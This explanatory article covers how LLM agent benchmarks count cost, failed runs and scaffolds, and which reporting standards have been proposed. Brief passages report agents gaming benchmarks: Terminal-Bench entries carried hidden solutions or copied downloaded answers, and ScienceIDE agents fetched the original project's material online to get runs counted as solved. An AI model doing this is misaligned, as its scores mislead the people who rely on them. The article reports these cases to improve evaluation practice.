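The best measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues argue that dollars are a poor measure for scientific comparisons of models, because prices change and some companies can offer lower ones. But buyers pay in dollars, and other measures can mislead them. In one chart, the company Mistral used the number of active parameters (those used for each token) to represent cost. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B cost about the same, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral in June 2024.

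Yang and Shi's agent team compared somewhat better with the single agent in dollars than in tokens. Under the limit, the team used about three to six times as many completion tokens in a median conversation but cost only 1.4 to 3.1 times as much, partly because both totals include the simulated customer. Without the customer, the team cost 2.3 to 4 times as much. The single agent was both cheaper and more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations for which the researchers had prices.

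A team can finish sooner than a single agent, but only if its agents work in parallel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that subagents run one after another unless a developer arranges otherwise. Replacing a parallel team with one agent that plays every role may save tokens but take longer.

*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) sets separate limits on token cost and time. In one of its examples, a team of reasoning models cost $2.00 and took 505 seconds, far above practical limits of about $0.50 and 100 seconds. AgentBalance first chooses a model for each role from 14 candidates and then decides which agents should communicate. Its largest performance improvements over other methods were 10% at the same token cost and 22% at the same latency. These improvements don't isolate the effect of the topology, since Cai and colleagues found that changing the models affected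 the balance of cost and performance more than changing the connections did.

AgentBalance's limits apply to the average over all tasks, whereas Yang and Shi's apply to each conversation. Suppose a team uses 2,000 tokens on each of nine easy tasks and 30,000 on a hard one. Its average is 4,800, so it meets an average limit of 5,000, but a limit of 10,000 per task would stop it on the hard one. A team that occasionally needs a lot of compute could therefore look better under an average limit than under a per-task limit.

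A system may also have several limits at once. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent six: iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and hand-offs. In its example, an orchestrator has 100 calls and 500,000 tokens, and its three subagents together receive all 100 calls but only 160,000 tokens. This team could run out of calls with most of the tokens unused. The subagents also get 120, 60 and 30 seconds. The paper's rule adds these up to 210 seconds, although the three could finish in 120 if they ran in parallel.

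## What papers and evaluation code disclose

Anyone repeating these comparisons needs to know how many tokens each system used and what happened to failed runs. Several groups have looked for this information in evaluation code and published papers and found much of it missing.

### How evaluation code handles failed runs

Masters and colleagues audited 50 public code repositories in April 2026. They chose actively maintained projects that produce a number researchers would cite, such as a benchmark score. The sample includes coding benchmarks and scaffolds, web and desktop benchmarks, general evaluation tools, and 15 frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning. A repository qualified only if its own code combined individual results into a score. This ruled out the coding agent OpenHands, which keeps its evaluation code in a separate repository.

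The researchers read one fixed version of each repository to see what it does when a run crashes, times out or gives an answer that the grader can't parse. They then rated it from 0 to 3:

| Rating | What happens to failures | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | They change the headline score without any notice | 11 |
| 2 | The code drops or converts them, with no visible count | 31 |
| 1 | The code logs them, but not beside the score | 9 |
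| 0 | The code reports them beside the score | 0 |

The entries add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals has two ratings, one for its SimpleQA test and one for its other tests.

So none of the 50 repositories shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to its headline score. What they do instead varies a lot:

- AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, calculates accuracy only over runs that ended without an error. If an agent solves 45 of 100 tasks and 10 runs end in errors, its accuracy is 50% rather than 45%.
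- The coding tool Aider's benchmark counts a crashed run as a failed task. That is a reasonable rule, but a reader can't tell crashes from wrong answers.
- OpenAI Evals can use a model as a judge. If it can't parse the judge's reply, it gives the answer the lowest available score.

Even programs for the same benchmark can handle the same error differently. Masters and colleagues worked out from the code how several would handle a timeout in a SWE-bench test environment. The official evaluation harness would count a failure, while the training library Verifiers might retry and recover. With SWE-agent or mini-swe-agent, the task could be missing from the total.

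A code path like this shows what would happen to a failed run, but not how often runs fail or whether any published score changed. The researchers also picked the repositories by hand, so the result isn't an estimate for all evaluation code. Readers can recover some of the missing counts. The full output of HELM, a general evaluation tool with a rating of 1, has enough detail to work out how many results are missing.

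Stating how failed runs are counted takes only a sentence or two. For an audit of its tasks, *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific code into tasks for agents, excludes grader crashes and other infrastructure errors from the denominator but counts an agent running out of time as a failure.

### Three scoring discrepancies

Masters and colleagues also collected 37 cases in which two conventions lead to different results. Of these, 22 concern task success, nine concern cost or tokens, and six concern time. Here is one of each:

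- Success: The model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with the evaluation code from Berkeley. It scored 48.8% with another widely used program, lm-evaluation-harness. The model was identical, but the programs worded the prompts differently and had different ways of extracting the answer.
- Cost: When a model call has to be retried, SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt, while mini-swe-agent counts only the last. SWE-agent's cost for such a task is 30% to 100% higher. Masters and colleagues call this an overstatement, but if the provider charged for the earlier attempts, SWE-agent's figure is the correct one.
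- Time: OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, has two scripts that can run the same task. Their times differ by at least 30 seconds because of a fixed wait, plus 5 to 15 seconds for starting a virtual machine. The repository doesn't warn users that the times aren't comparable.

Some of the 37 cases are weaker evidence about reporting rules than others. The researchers classify only five as applying two rules to the same output, call or run. One of those five compares SWE-agent with another scaffold, Agentless, and the two submitted different fixes. The other four concern tokens or cost. In the MMLU case, the different prompts could have changed the model's answers as well as how they were graded. In one timing case, the same training job took 5,189 seconds in one framework and 1,657 in another, but the second framework may simply be faster.

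### The same outputs, graded again

A regrading experiment gives cleaner evidence. Masters and colleagues took public archives of agents' and models' outputs and changed only the reporting rule.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Variants of the evaluation code | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Variants of the evaluation code | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing submissions count as failures, or don't count | 2.3 |
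| BrowseComp | Fixed rules, or a model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Final state of the database, or the tool calls made | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench | Better than the median human entrant, or a gold medal | 20.9 |

The figure for SWE-bench Verified is the change in the gap between the success rates of SWE-agent and Agentless, both running GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless on four. If these count as failures, Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points. Excluding them raises SWE-agent's success rate from about 23% to 26% and barely changes Agentless's, so the gap shrinks to 13.3 points.

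On τ-bench, the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed depending on whether the scoring rule checked the final database or compared an agent's tool calls with the expected ones. An agent that makes the right changes through different tool calls can pass the database check but fail the comparison. If a company only cares about the result, the database check is the better rule.

The pass rate changes most in MLE-bench, where agents enter 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle and their entries are ranked against the human ones. The archived submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% if passing meant beating the median entrant and 13.3% if it meant winning gold. This comparison needs the most care because neither threshold is the benchmark's official rule. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses the share of attempts that win any medal, including bronze.

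The two pass rates therefore measure different levels of achievement, and we should expect them to differ. The original paper has a similar spread. Its best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, beat the median in 29.4% of attempts, won a medal in 16.9% and won gold in 9.4%. Readers of the paper can see the difference because all three numbers are in one table, but someone could later quote one of them as the agent's "pass rate" without giving the definition.

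The number of attempts matters just as much. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt per competition to 34.1% with eight. Recent papers that use MLE-bench have chosen different rules:

- *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in 54 of the 75 competitions (72%), counting any competition where at least one of three runs won one. Its cost figures leave out the accelerator hardware.
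- *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 86% of competitions, but from one run on each of seven competitions. For competing agents with several runs, it uses the top of their reported range.
- *Praxist* (2026) gives one final result per competition. It doesn't compare these with the public leaderboard, whose entries are averages over several runs.

All three papers state their rules, so a careful reader would know not to rank 86% above 72%. A table that copied only the percentages would omit those rules.

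Masters and colleagues conclude that reporting rules matter more as evaluations become more complex. Six benchmarks are too few to establish this, and SWE-bench Verified, one of the more complex ones, changed by only 2.3 points. The experiment could also include only archives that allowed at least two rules. It is good evidence that a reporting rule can change a ranking, but it doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

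### What twelve benchmark papers left out

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model that differed by about ten points. They could not tell from the published material whether the scores were comparable.

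Their audit has five fields. Each gets 1 if the information is disclosed, 0.5 if it is partly disclosed and 0 if it is absent. A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it. These are the mean scores:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
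| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Cost was the field most often missing, and all eight agent benchmarks scored zero on it. Failure breakdowns were next, missing from four of the eight. To get full marks for a breakdown, a paper had to name the kinds of failure, count them and connect them to tasks, so a paragraph about typical mistakes wasn't enough.

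No agent benchmark got full marks for its scaffold and environment, but full marks require a paper to identify its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. A version label such as "latest" earns only partial credit because it can later point to different software, so a paper could describe its scaffold perfectly and still get 0.5.

The zero for cost is wrong in at least one case. The audit gave MLE-bench no credit, but Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens for one run through all 75 competitions, and they give the computing time as 1,800 GPU-hours. The audit's rules require only token counts, dollars or elapsed time, so the paper should have received full marks, which would raise the agent benchmarks' mean for cost to 0.13. A web version of the paper failed to load, so the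 auditor scored it from the abstract and the repository's introductory page. The same happened with OSWorld, so its scores are doubtful too.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had the highest overall score of the eight, 0.70, partly because it has a proper table of failures. In its database tests, for example, 53.3% of runs ended because the model's reply was in the wrong format. For cost, however, it gives only the approximate number of model calls, about 4,000 for the development set and 13,000 for the test set. The main text has no totals for tokens or dollars.

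Even the call counts seem to be planning estimates. The paper lists an expected number of rounds for each type of task, and these add up to about 11,000 for the test set. The real number would depend on the model, because a model that gets stuck keeps making calls until it reaches the limit. The scaffold cuts the history to about 3,500 tokens per call, so a model could read at most about 46 million tokens over 13,000 calls. The true total could be far lower, and we can't tell from the calls alone how much the model wrote. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered partial credit for the call counts but settled on zero.

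Other scores also depended on judgment. The original SWE-bench paper got zero for its scaffold because it gave models a prompt and asked for one fix, but "not applicable" would have been equally defensible. One person scored every paper in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores in either direction. The sample contains only papers that introduced benchmarks, and later papers that test new agents on those benchmarks may disclose more or less.

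### Reporting in healthcare-agent papers

*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) reports a much larger review, limited to healthcare agents. The review used GPT-5.1 to assess how completely 279 papers reported five kinds of information. The percentages exclude papers to which a category didn't apply.

| Category | Complete | Partial | Missing | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and architecture | 40 | 188 | 32 | 84.6% |
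| Governance and safety | 48 | 176 | 55 | 82.8% |
| Provenance and reproducibility | 61 | 189 | 28 | 78.1% |
| Benchmark process | 191 | 68 | 13 | 29.8% |
| Evaluation | 204 | 62 | 9 | 25.8% |

Most of these papers describe how an agent was tested better than they describe the agent itself. But "incomplete" includes partial descriptions, and only 12% of papers had no usable information about runtime and architecture. That category is also broad, covering the agent's components, workflow, memory, tools, model and intended clinical use, so a paper can be rated incomplete for many reasons. Part of the gap between 84.6% and 25.8% may therefore come from the scoring scheme.

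Li and Tao's review can't show how often papers report cost, because it groups cost with five other topics under "benchmark process". Li and Tao took their papers from two existing surveys rather than a systematic search. Their software checked GPT-5.1's evidence against the papers, but no panel of human reviewers decided the final labels.

### When the paper and the code differ

A detail missing from a paper may still be in its code, configuration files or logs. Problems can also be in the code rather than the paper, as with AgentBench. Its paper was the only one of the eight on agent benchmarks to get full marks for its breakdown of failures, but the version of its code that Masters and colleagues read leaves runs with errors out of the accuracy calculation. That version dates from 2026, so it may not be the code behind the 2023 results.

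Even configuration files can differ from the settings used in a run. In an early *ScienceIDE* experiment, the task files set agents to have no internet access, but 19 setup scripts had changed that setting to allow it. The researchers discovered this only by inspecting the traces of 5,314 runs. They confirmed 21 cases in which an agent had downloaded material from the original project, and the benchmark had counted 13 of those runs as solved.

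## Proposed reporting standards

Under four proposals from 2026, researchers would publish much of the information that these audits found missing. Yue and colleagues wrote a checklist for papers about workflows, and Zhang and colleagues designed a card that describes the scaffold. Masters and colleagues developed a format for storing the runs themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that collects results from many sources and marks what each one leaves out.

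### What ran, how it varied and what it cost

The checklist by Yue and colleagues is meant to show whether a gain came from a better workflow or from something else. Its ten parts fall into four groups:

- What ran: how the paper represents the workflow (code or a graph format), which parts of the structure can change, and which models, tools, checkers and memory it uses.
- How it varied: graph measures such as depth and edit count, trace statistics such as retries and reasons for stopping, seeds and repeated runs, and robustness tests.
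- What it cost: the one-time cost of finding the workflow, and the cost of each run in tokens, calls, time and dollars.
- Why it failed: example traces, cases where checkers disagreed, and tests that remove one part of the structure.

Yue and colleagues also count safeguards as part of the workflow, including spending caps, loop detection and the fallback when a tool fails.

Authors could take most of these entries from their code and logs. But they would need new runs to test robustness to paraphrased requests, broken tools or tight budgets, and to test the workflow with parts removed. That is a lot of work for what Yue and colleagues call a minimum protocol. Even a complete report may not show whether a gain came from a new connection, a new checker or extra compute. Yue and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest replaying runs with one decision changed.

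### The Harness Card and the 2×2 test

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, so that readers can see whether two scores came from comparable scaffolds. The card has seven layers. This is a shortened version, with the entries for the full scaffold in their own experiment:

| Layer | Minimum fields include | Entry for the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, network access, time and step limits | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
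| Tools | Tool list, input format, error messages | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size cap, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarized, five retrieved |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, delegation | Up to three attempts, can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | Logs, traces, whether failures can be audited | Full traces, last 10 checkpoints kept |
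| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests, final validation | Self-checks, output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Allowlist-oriented tool rules |

The example leaves out some of the card's minimum fields. For instance, it doesn't state whether agents had network access, which matters on SWE-bench because the real fixes are online. The card also has no fields for money spent, tokens used or the number of repeated runs, which Zhang and colleagues report separately for their experiment.

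A card describes a scaffold but can't show how much it affected the score. To measure that effect, Zhang and colleagues propose running every model in every scaffold, with at least two of each, while keeping the tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules the same. The scaffolds have to differ in a way that could plausibly affect the score, such as how they shorten the history or recover from errors.

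HAL's web-browsing results have this shape, although they don't come from a controlled experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 trailed o3 by 2.3 points in SeeAct and led it by 11.0 in Browser-Use. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps:

11.0 − (−2.3) = 13.3 points

In a small 2×2 test, chance variation can easily look like an interaction. With 100 tasks, one run per cell and the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han measured, each gap between two scores has a standard error of 3.6 points. The interaction is the difference between two such gaps, so its standard error is √2 × 3.6 = 5.1 points. It would have to be about ten points to be convincing.

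Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the variance across scaffolds and across models, their ratio, the number of ranking reversals, and partial eta-squared:

η² = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS_interaction is the variation due to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and SS_error is the unexplained variation. Zhang and colleagues warn that this number tends to be too high in small grids. They also want rank reversals counted separately, because a high value doesn't guarantee that any occurred.

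Zhang and colleagues propose three further measures to explain why one scaffold does better than another. The recovery rate is the chance that a run gets back on track within k steps of a detected error. Context retention is the share of relevant files, tests and constraints still in the model's context at each step. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting an error and the model receiving a correction. They didn't calculate any of these for their experiment, so it isn't yet clear how useful the measures are.

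### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues start from a different problem. A paper may describe its scoring rule perfectly, but if the authors discard the runs, nobody can apply another rule or study something the paper didn't measure. A rollout card therefore has four parts:

- The rollout record holds the task, the agents and the links between them, every message and tool call, the results, the files produced, timing and failures.
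- The registry of reporting rules names each rule behind a published score, with its code or version where available.
- A "drops manifest" for each rule lists what it read, filtered out or ignored.
- The release information explains any limits on access and anything the authors removed.

Suppose a card for workflow B gives a success rate of 69%, and the reporting rule uses only the final test result and the reason each run ended. The manifest would show that the score doesn't take into account the timing of the steps or the messages between agents. A reader who wants to know whether the workers ran in parallel would then know to check the full record.

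Masters and colleagues tested the value of old records by reanalyzing four public releases. In one, a study of tool safety called GAP, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls. In another, a theorem-proving agent's longer searches were less likely to end in a proof, perhaps because harder theorems take longer. The original reports included neither analysis.

Software can log which fields a rule reads, but it can't always determine what omitting the others means, so whoever writes a custom rule still has to explain that. A rollout card lets other people replace a bad rule, but it doesn't improve the rule.

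### Evaluation Cards

Ghosh and colleagues designed their cards for readers who want to know whether they can rely on a score. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who conduct or use evaluations. Their framework covers five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication.

The website draws on existing databases instead of making every developer fill in a new form. Each card has four signals:

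- Reproducibility: are the basic settings for a rerun available?
- Completeness: how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark exists?
- Provenance: did the model's developer or someone else report the score?
- Comparability: do different reports of the result disagree, and did their setups differ?

The settings required to rerun an agent benchmark are temperature (how random the model's output is), maximum output length, scaffold, evaluation plan and limits. The evaluation plan and limits were missing for every agent result in the collection. Of all results, including those for ordinary models, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

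These figures probably underestimate how much researchers disclose. They cover only what is in the databases, so a limit stated only in a paper's text could count as missing. Similarly, the median benchmark had 10.7% of its description fields filled in, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of those fields.

The comparability signal is also rough because it flags any difference above 5%, regardless of the number of tasks. Of 181 sets of scores from more than one organization, 94 exceeded that threshold. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, chance alone could often cause such a difference.

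### The proposals side by side

For Evaluation Cards, the table covers only the fields needed to rerun an agent test.

| Information | Workflow checklist | Harness Card | Rollout card | Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | Graph, routing and permitted changes | Agent loop and delegation | Agents and links in each run | Scaffold only |
| Model calls | Number of calls | Step limit | Every call on record | No separate field |
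| Tools | Tool list and number of calls | Tool list, formats and error handling | Every tool call and result | No separate field |
| Cost | Search and running costs | No field | Calculable if the record includes tokens | Limits, but not spending |
| Failures | Counts, retries, fallbacks and examples | Retry rules and whether failures are auditable | Status of each run and treatment in the score | No separate field |
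| Repeats | Seeds and repeated runs | No field | Every run behind the score | Comparison of separate reports |
| Raw traces | Representative examples | Description of what was logged | Full, redacted or restricted | No separate field |

The checklist comes closest to covering everything in a short document. A rollout card contains more information, but readers have to work harder to extract it. The two would go well together, with the checklist as a summary and the rollout card as the evidence behind it.

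### A report on workflows A and B

The report below applies these ideas to the two workflows from the worked example. It keeps that example's fictional calls, tokens, costs and success rates and adds some more fictional details. Both workflows attempted the same 250 tasks twice, for 500 runs each.

| Line | Workflow A | Workflow B | Comparison it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model, default effort | Same model in every role | Whether a different model could explain the gap |
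| Scaffold | Version 2.3 | Version 2.3 | Old results against new ones |
| Topology | One agent in a loop | Planner, three separate workers, aggregator that writes the answer | One agent against a team |
| Tools and network | Command line, no internet | Same, for workers only | Whether extra tools or online answers could explain the gap |
| Limit per run | 500,000 tokens, cached input included | Same | Performance under the same cap |
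| Model calls, tool calls | 10, 9 | 32, 27 | Amount of activity |
| New input, cached input, output | 12,000, 63,000, 5,000 tokens | 71,000, 189,000, 18,000 tokens | Cost at other prices |
| Cost per run, without cache discount | $0.20 | $0.70 | Cost per success and per extra success |
| Time per run | 60 seconds | 72 seconds | Waiting time |
| Cost of finding the design | None | $500, 40 designs tried | Full cost at different volumes |
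| Solved | 300 of 500 | 345 of 500 | Success rates |
| No submission, counted as failure | 12 hit the limit, 8 crashed | 25 hit the limit, 15 crashed | Scores under another reporting rule |
| Success rate by attempt | 61.2%, 58.8% | 68.4%, 69.6% | The gap against normal variation |
| Tasks solved on only one attempt | 50 of 250 | 41 of 250 | The value of a second try |
| Traces and task results | Public for all runs | Public for all runs | Success on the same tasks, and new questions |

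The line on missing submissions lets readers recalculate B's lead without the runs that submitted nothing. The reported rates are 60% and 69%. Without those runs, they become 300/480 = 62.5% and 345/460 = 75%, and the gap grows from 9 to 12.5 percentage points. A company that cares about finished work should use the reported rates. Someone who thinks the crashes came from a faulty test server might also want to see the recalculated ones.

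A solved 125 of the 250 tasks on both attempts and 50 on only one, so at least one attempt succeeded on 175 tasks, or 70%. With a selector that always picked the successful attempt, two runs of A would slightly beat B for $0.40 instead of $0.70. A selector that picked correctly on 80% of the 50 tasks with split results would reach only 66%. Readers couldn't calculate either percentage from the two success rates alone.

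The report still can't show why B does better. B's planner may divide the tasks well, or the three workers may simply give B more chances to solve each one. Running A three times and passing the results to B's aggregator could test this, at a cost of about $0.68 per task. If that version also solved 69% of the tasks, there would be little reason to credit the planner.

### What leaderboards now show

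Agent leaderboards often name the scaffold as well as the model. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that each combination of the two gets its own row on that benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval. (Snorkel AI is a data company that supports several agent benchmarks.)

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which tests whether agents can keep extending their own code as the requirements change, has one of the more informative leaderboards. In November 2026 it listed the scaffold's name and version, the effort setting and the cost for each of its 34 runs. With these columns, readers can see what changed between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at two effort levels in the same version of Claude Code, and the higher-effort run cost four times as much and solved four fewer of the 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra also ran at two effort levels, but in different versions of Codex, so either change could explain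 the five-stage difference between its runs.

However, the columns don't explain all the differences in scores. GPT-5.3-Codex has three entries with the same scaffold version and effort level, which scored 26.0%, 23.5% and 21.4%. That spread is as large as the gap between first and eighth place. The table doesn't show whether the three entries are repeats or differ in some other setting.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of professional work, gives running time and output tokens but no scaffold version or dollar cost. It also charts the best result by scaffold, with a warning that some scaffolds ran with many more models than others. The chart gives Claude Code a best score of 15.8%, but the main table has a Claude Code entry at 43.4%, so the chart may come from older runs.

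Details about an agent's setup and cost can be lost when someone summarizes a leaderboard. On the Agents' Last Exam page, a short list of SlopCode Bench results shows "GPT-5.5" and "28.06%". The full leaderboard shows that this score came from Codex version 0.124.0 at high effort and cost $1.51 per stage.

Terminal-Bench, which runs on the Harbor platform, has stricter rules for submissions. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts per task for version 2.1 and doesn't allow changes to the time limits or computing resources. Entrants must name the agent and its models and upload the configuration and results, which then become public. Harbor also has a language model examine the traces.

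Entrants can combine several batches of runs, for example to "rerun failed tasks". Harbor's instructions don't specify whether a failed task is one that crashed or one the agent didn't solve, or how the additional attempts affect the average. If entrants could repeat only unsolved tasks and keep the successes, their scores would be too high.

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard showed effort, cost and a margin of error for each entry. The top two entries were nearly tied on accuracy, at 83.8% ± 1.2 and 83.1% ± 1.1, but the second cost almost four times as much ($2,059 compared with $553). The fourth-ranked entry scored 79.3% for $134.

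Cheating was one reason Terminal-Bench made its rules stricter. Its *leaderboard integrity update* describes an agent with encrypted solutions in its program, another that received the test files, and a third that downloaded solutions and copied them into its own instructions. The company behind the second called it an accident. The organizers responded by requiring traces for every successful attempt on version 2.0. This is a sensible way to catch false successes, but it doesn't help anyone study failures because entrants don't have to submit traces of failed attempts.

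### Official guidance

In the United States, the main document is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft is voluntary guidance that covers both language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

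The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, including the number of attempts per task, and qualify their claims. It also recommends that they consider publishing results for each task as well as averages. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

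The comment recommends that NIST go further on repeated runs and transcripts. It describes running each task five times and recommends reporting how much the outcome varies on each task. An agent with a 70% success rate might always fail the same 30% of tasks, in which case a company can route those tasks to people. Another agent with the same rate might fail unpredictably, which is harder to manage. The comment also uses transcripts from τ-bench to identify incorrect charges and refunds, which a success rate can't distinguish from harmless failures.

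NIST has separately advised evaluators to review transcripts for cheating and to standardize what agents may do on each benchmark. Without shared rules, one evaluator might allow an internet search that another treats as cheating.

International guidance is less specific about agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, put agent evaluations outside the scope of its July best-practice document. It notes that many of its practices still apply, but refers readers to NIST's draft and to METR for issues such as scaffold design. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out broader principles that are consistent with both documents. (ISED is the federal department for innovation and industry.)

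### Objections to disclosure

Zhang and colleagues answer the objection that better models will make scaffolds matter less by arguing that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. They point out that Claude Code's developers redesigned parts of it for newer models rather than removing them. They also cite a case in which automatically tuning a scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They call the gains from this method "double-digit", but this gain is 7.3 percentage points.

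These examples show that a scaffold can still help a strong model, but they don't rule out that its effect is shrinking. The objection may well be right about accuracy, because some strong models already score about the same in several well-maintained scaffolds. It is weaker on token use, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Researchers would also need to keep reporting their scaffolds to learn whether scaffolds still matter.

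Zhang and colleagues partly agree that using one fixed scaffold is simpler than disclosure, and they accept a shared scaffold as a valid way to compare models. But they are concerned that any scaffold suits some models better than others, and that fixing one leaves out improvements companies make to their own scaffolds.

One of their examples is less persuasive than it looks. They report that adding a search agent reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but the search agent raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models got the search agent, the gap between them could have changed by at most about 0.1 points, so they must have been almost tied without it. HAL's web-browsing results are better evidence for the same concern.

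Disclosure is still necessary when the scaffold is fixed, but it takes much less work because the organizers can publish one description for the whole leaderboard and update it when the scaffold changes.

People use whole systems, so evaluators should judge whole systems. Zhang and colleagues accept this argument for buyers and object only when someone presents a system's score as a ranking of models. But buyers also need to know exactly which system the evaluators tested. The Codex entries on SlopCode Bench range from version 0.93.0 to 0.159.2, and a score for an early version may not describe the current product.

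Companies won't reveal trade secrets, and some fields on the Harness Card, such as how a scaffold summarizes old steps, could be commercially valuable. Full traces may reveal even more, because they can include the scaffold's prompts. Masters and colleagues therefore let authors redact a record, restrict access to it or publish only a description. Each of these options makes the results harder to check, and nobody can regrade a run from a description alone.

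A company can disclose calls, tokens, costs and failed runs without explaining how its scaffold works. Harbor, for example, accepts a link to a product page instead of the agent's source code. An outside evaluator could check what the company keeps private by inspecting the traces under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing traces also risks exposing correct solutions, which future agents could find online or future models could learn in training.

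**Cards take time and people will fill them in badly.** Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that manual documentation of this kind has not been widely adopted, so they collect most of their data automatically. Automatic collection would also prevent some errors. In the ScienceIDE experiment, a card copied from the task files would have wrongly listed internet access as off. Trying to open a website automatically at the start of each run would have shown that it was on.

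The extra tests may cost less than critics expect. Zhang and colleagues report $215.79 in model fees for the final runs of their nine combinations of model and scaffold. Long tasks and expensive models would raise that figure considerably. Writing a card takes little work by comparison, so it makes sense to require one from everyone and leave larger experiments to those making broader claims.

A complete card can still accompany a misleading result. Zhang and colleagues note that disclosure alone may not stop a company from choosing the scaffold that makes its model look best. The company could describe that scaffold fully without mentioning the 20 others it tried. The workflow checklist would help because authors have to report how many candidates they evaluated.

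### Does disclosure improve practice?

There is good evidence that missing information causes problems, but little evidence that these standards fix them. None of the four proposals comes with a study of whether adopting it leads researchers to run fairer experiments or helps readers make better decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues received mostly positive comments in their interviews but have not yet done systematic usability tests. The reanalyses by Masters and colleagues show that saved runs are valuable. However, those runs came from existing archives, so the reanalyses don't show whether more authors will save their runs or whether anyone will look at them. Terminal-Bench's trace requirement should make cheating harder to hide, but the organizers announced it before they could measure any effect.

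A simple experiment could test whether the reporting form helps reviewers notice confounds. Researchers could give reviewers a paper with a planted confound, such as a comparison in which a team of agents has five times the token budget of a single agent. Half the reviewers would also get a completed report like the one for workflows A and B. If these reviewers didn't notice the confound more often than the others, the form would need changing.

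### Choosing a test design

A fixed scaffold is the best choice for comparing many models cheaply or tracking their progress over time, as long as the conclusion names the scaffold. Organizers should choose a scaffold that works with every model. Before they start, they should check for problems such as replies the scaffold can't parse.

Testing each model in its best scaffold makes more sense when the goal is to measure how much a model can do. For example, a safety evaluator might want to know whether any available system can carry out a dangerous task. The developers should then spend similar effort on each model and report that effort.

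Researchers should also choose the scaffold on tasks separate from those used for the reported score. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and each attempts the same 100 tasks once. If 13% of task outcomes flip between repeat runs, this variation gives each score a standard error of √(0.13/200), or 2.5 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about three points too high on average. A fresh test of the chosen scaffold avoids this bias.

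A full grid of models and scaffolds is worth the money when the claim is that one model is better in general, or that scaffolds matter more than models. The 2×2 test can reveal a large interaction, but two scaffolds are a small sample of those people use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that a reliable ranking doesn't imply reliable scores. Two scaffolds could put the models in the same order while one gives every model ten points more. The difference wouldn't matter to someone choosing the best model, but it would matter to a regulator who requires extra safeguards above a score of 50%. The regulator would have to specify the scaffold and budget along with the threshold.
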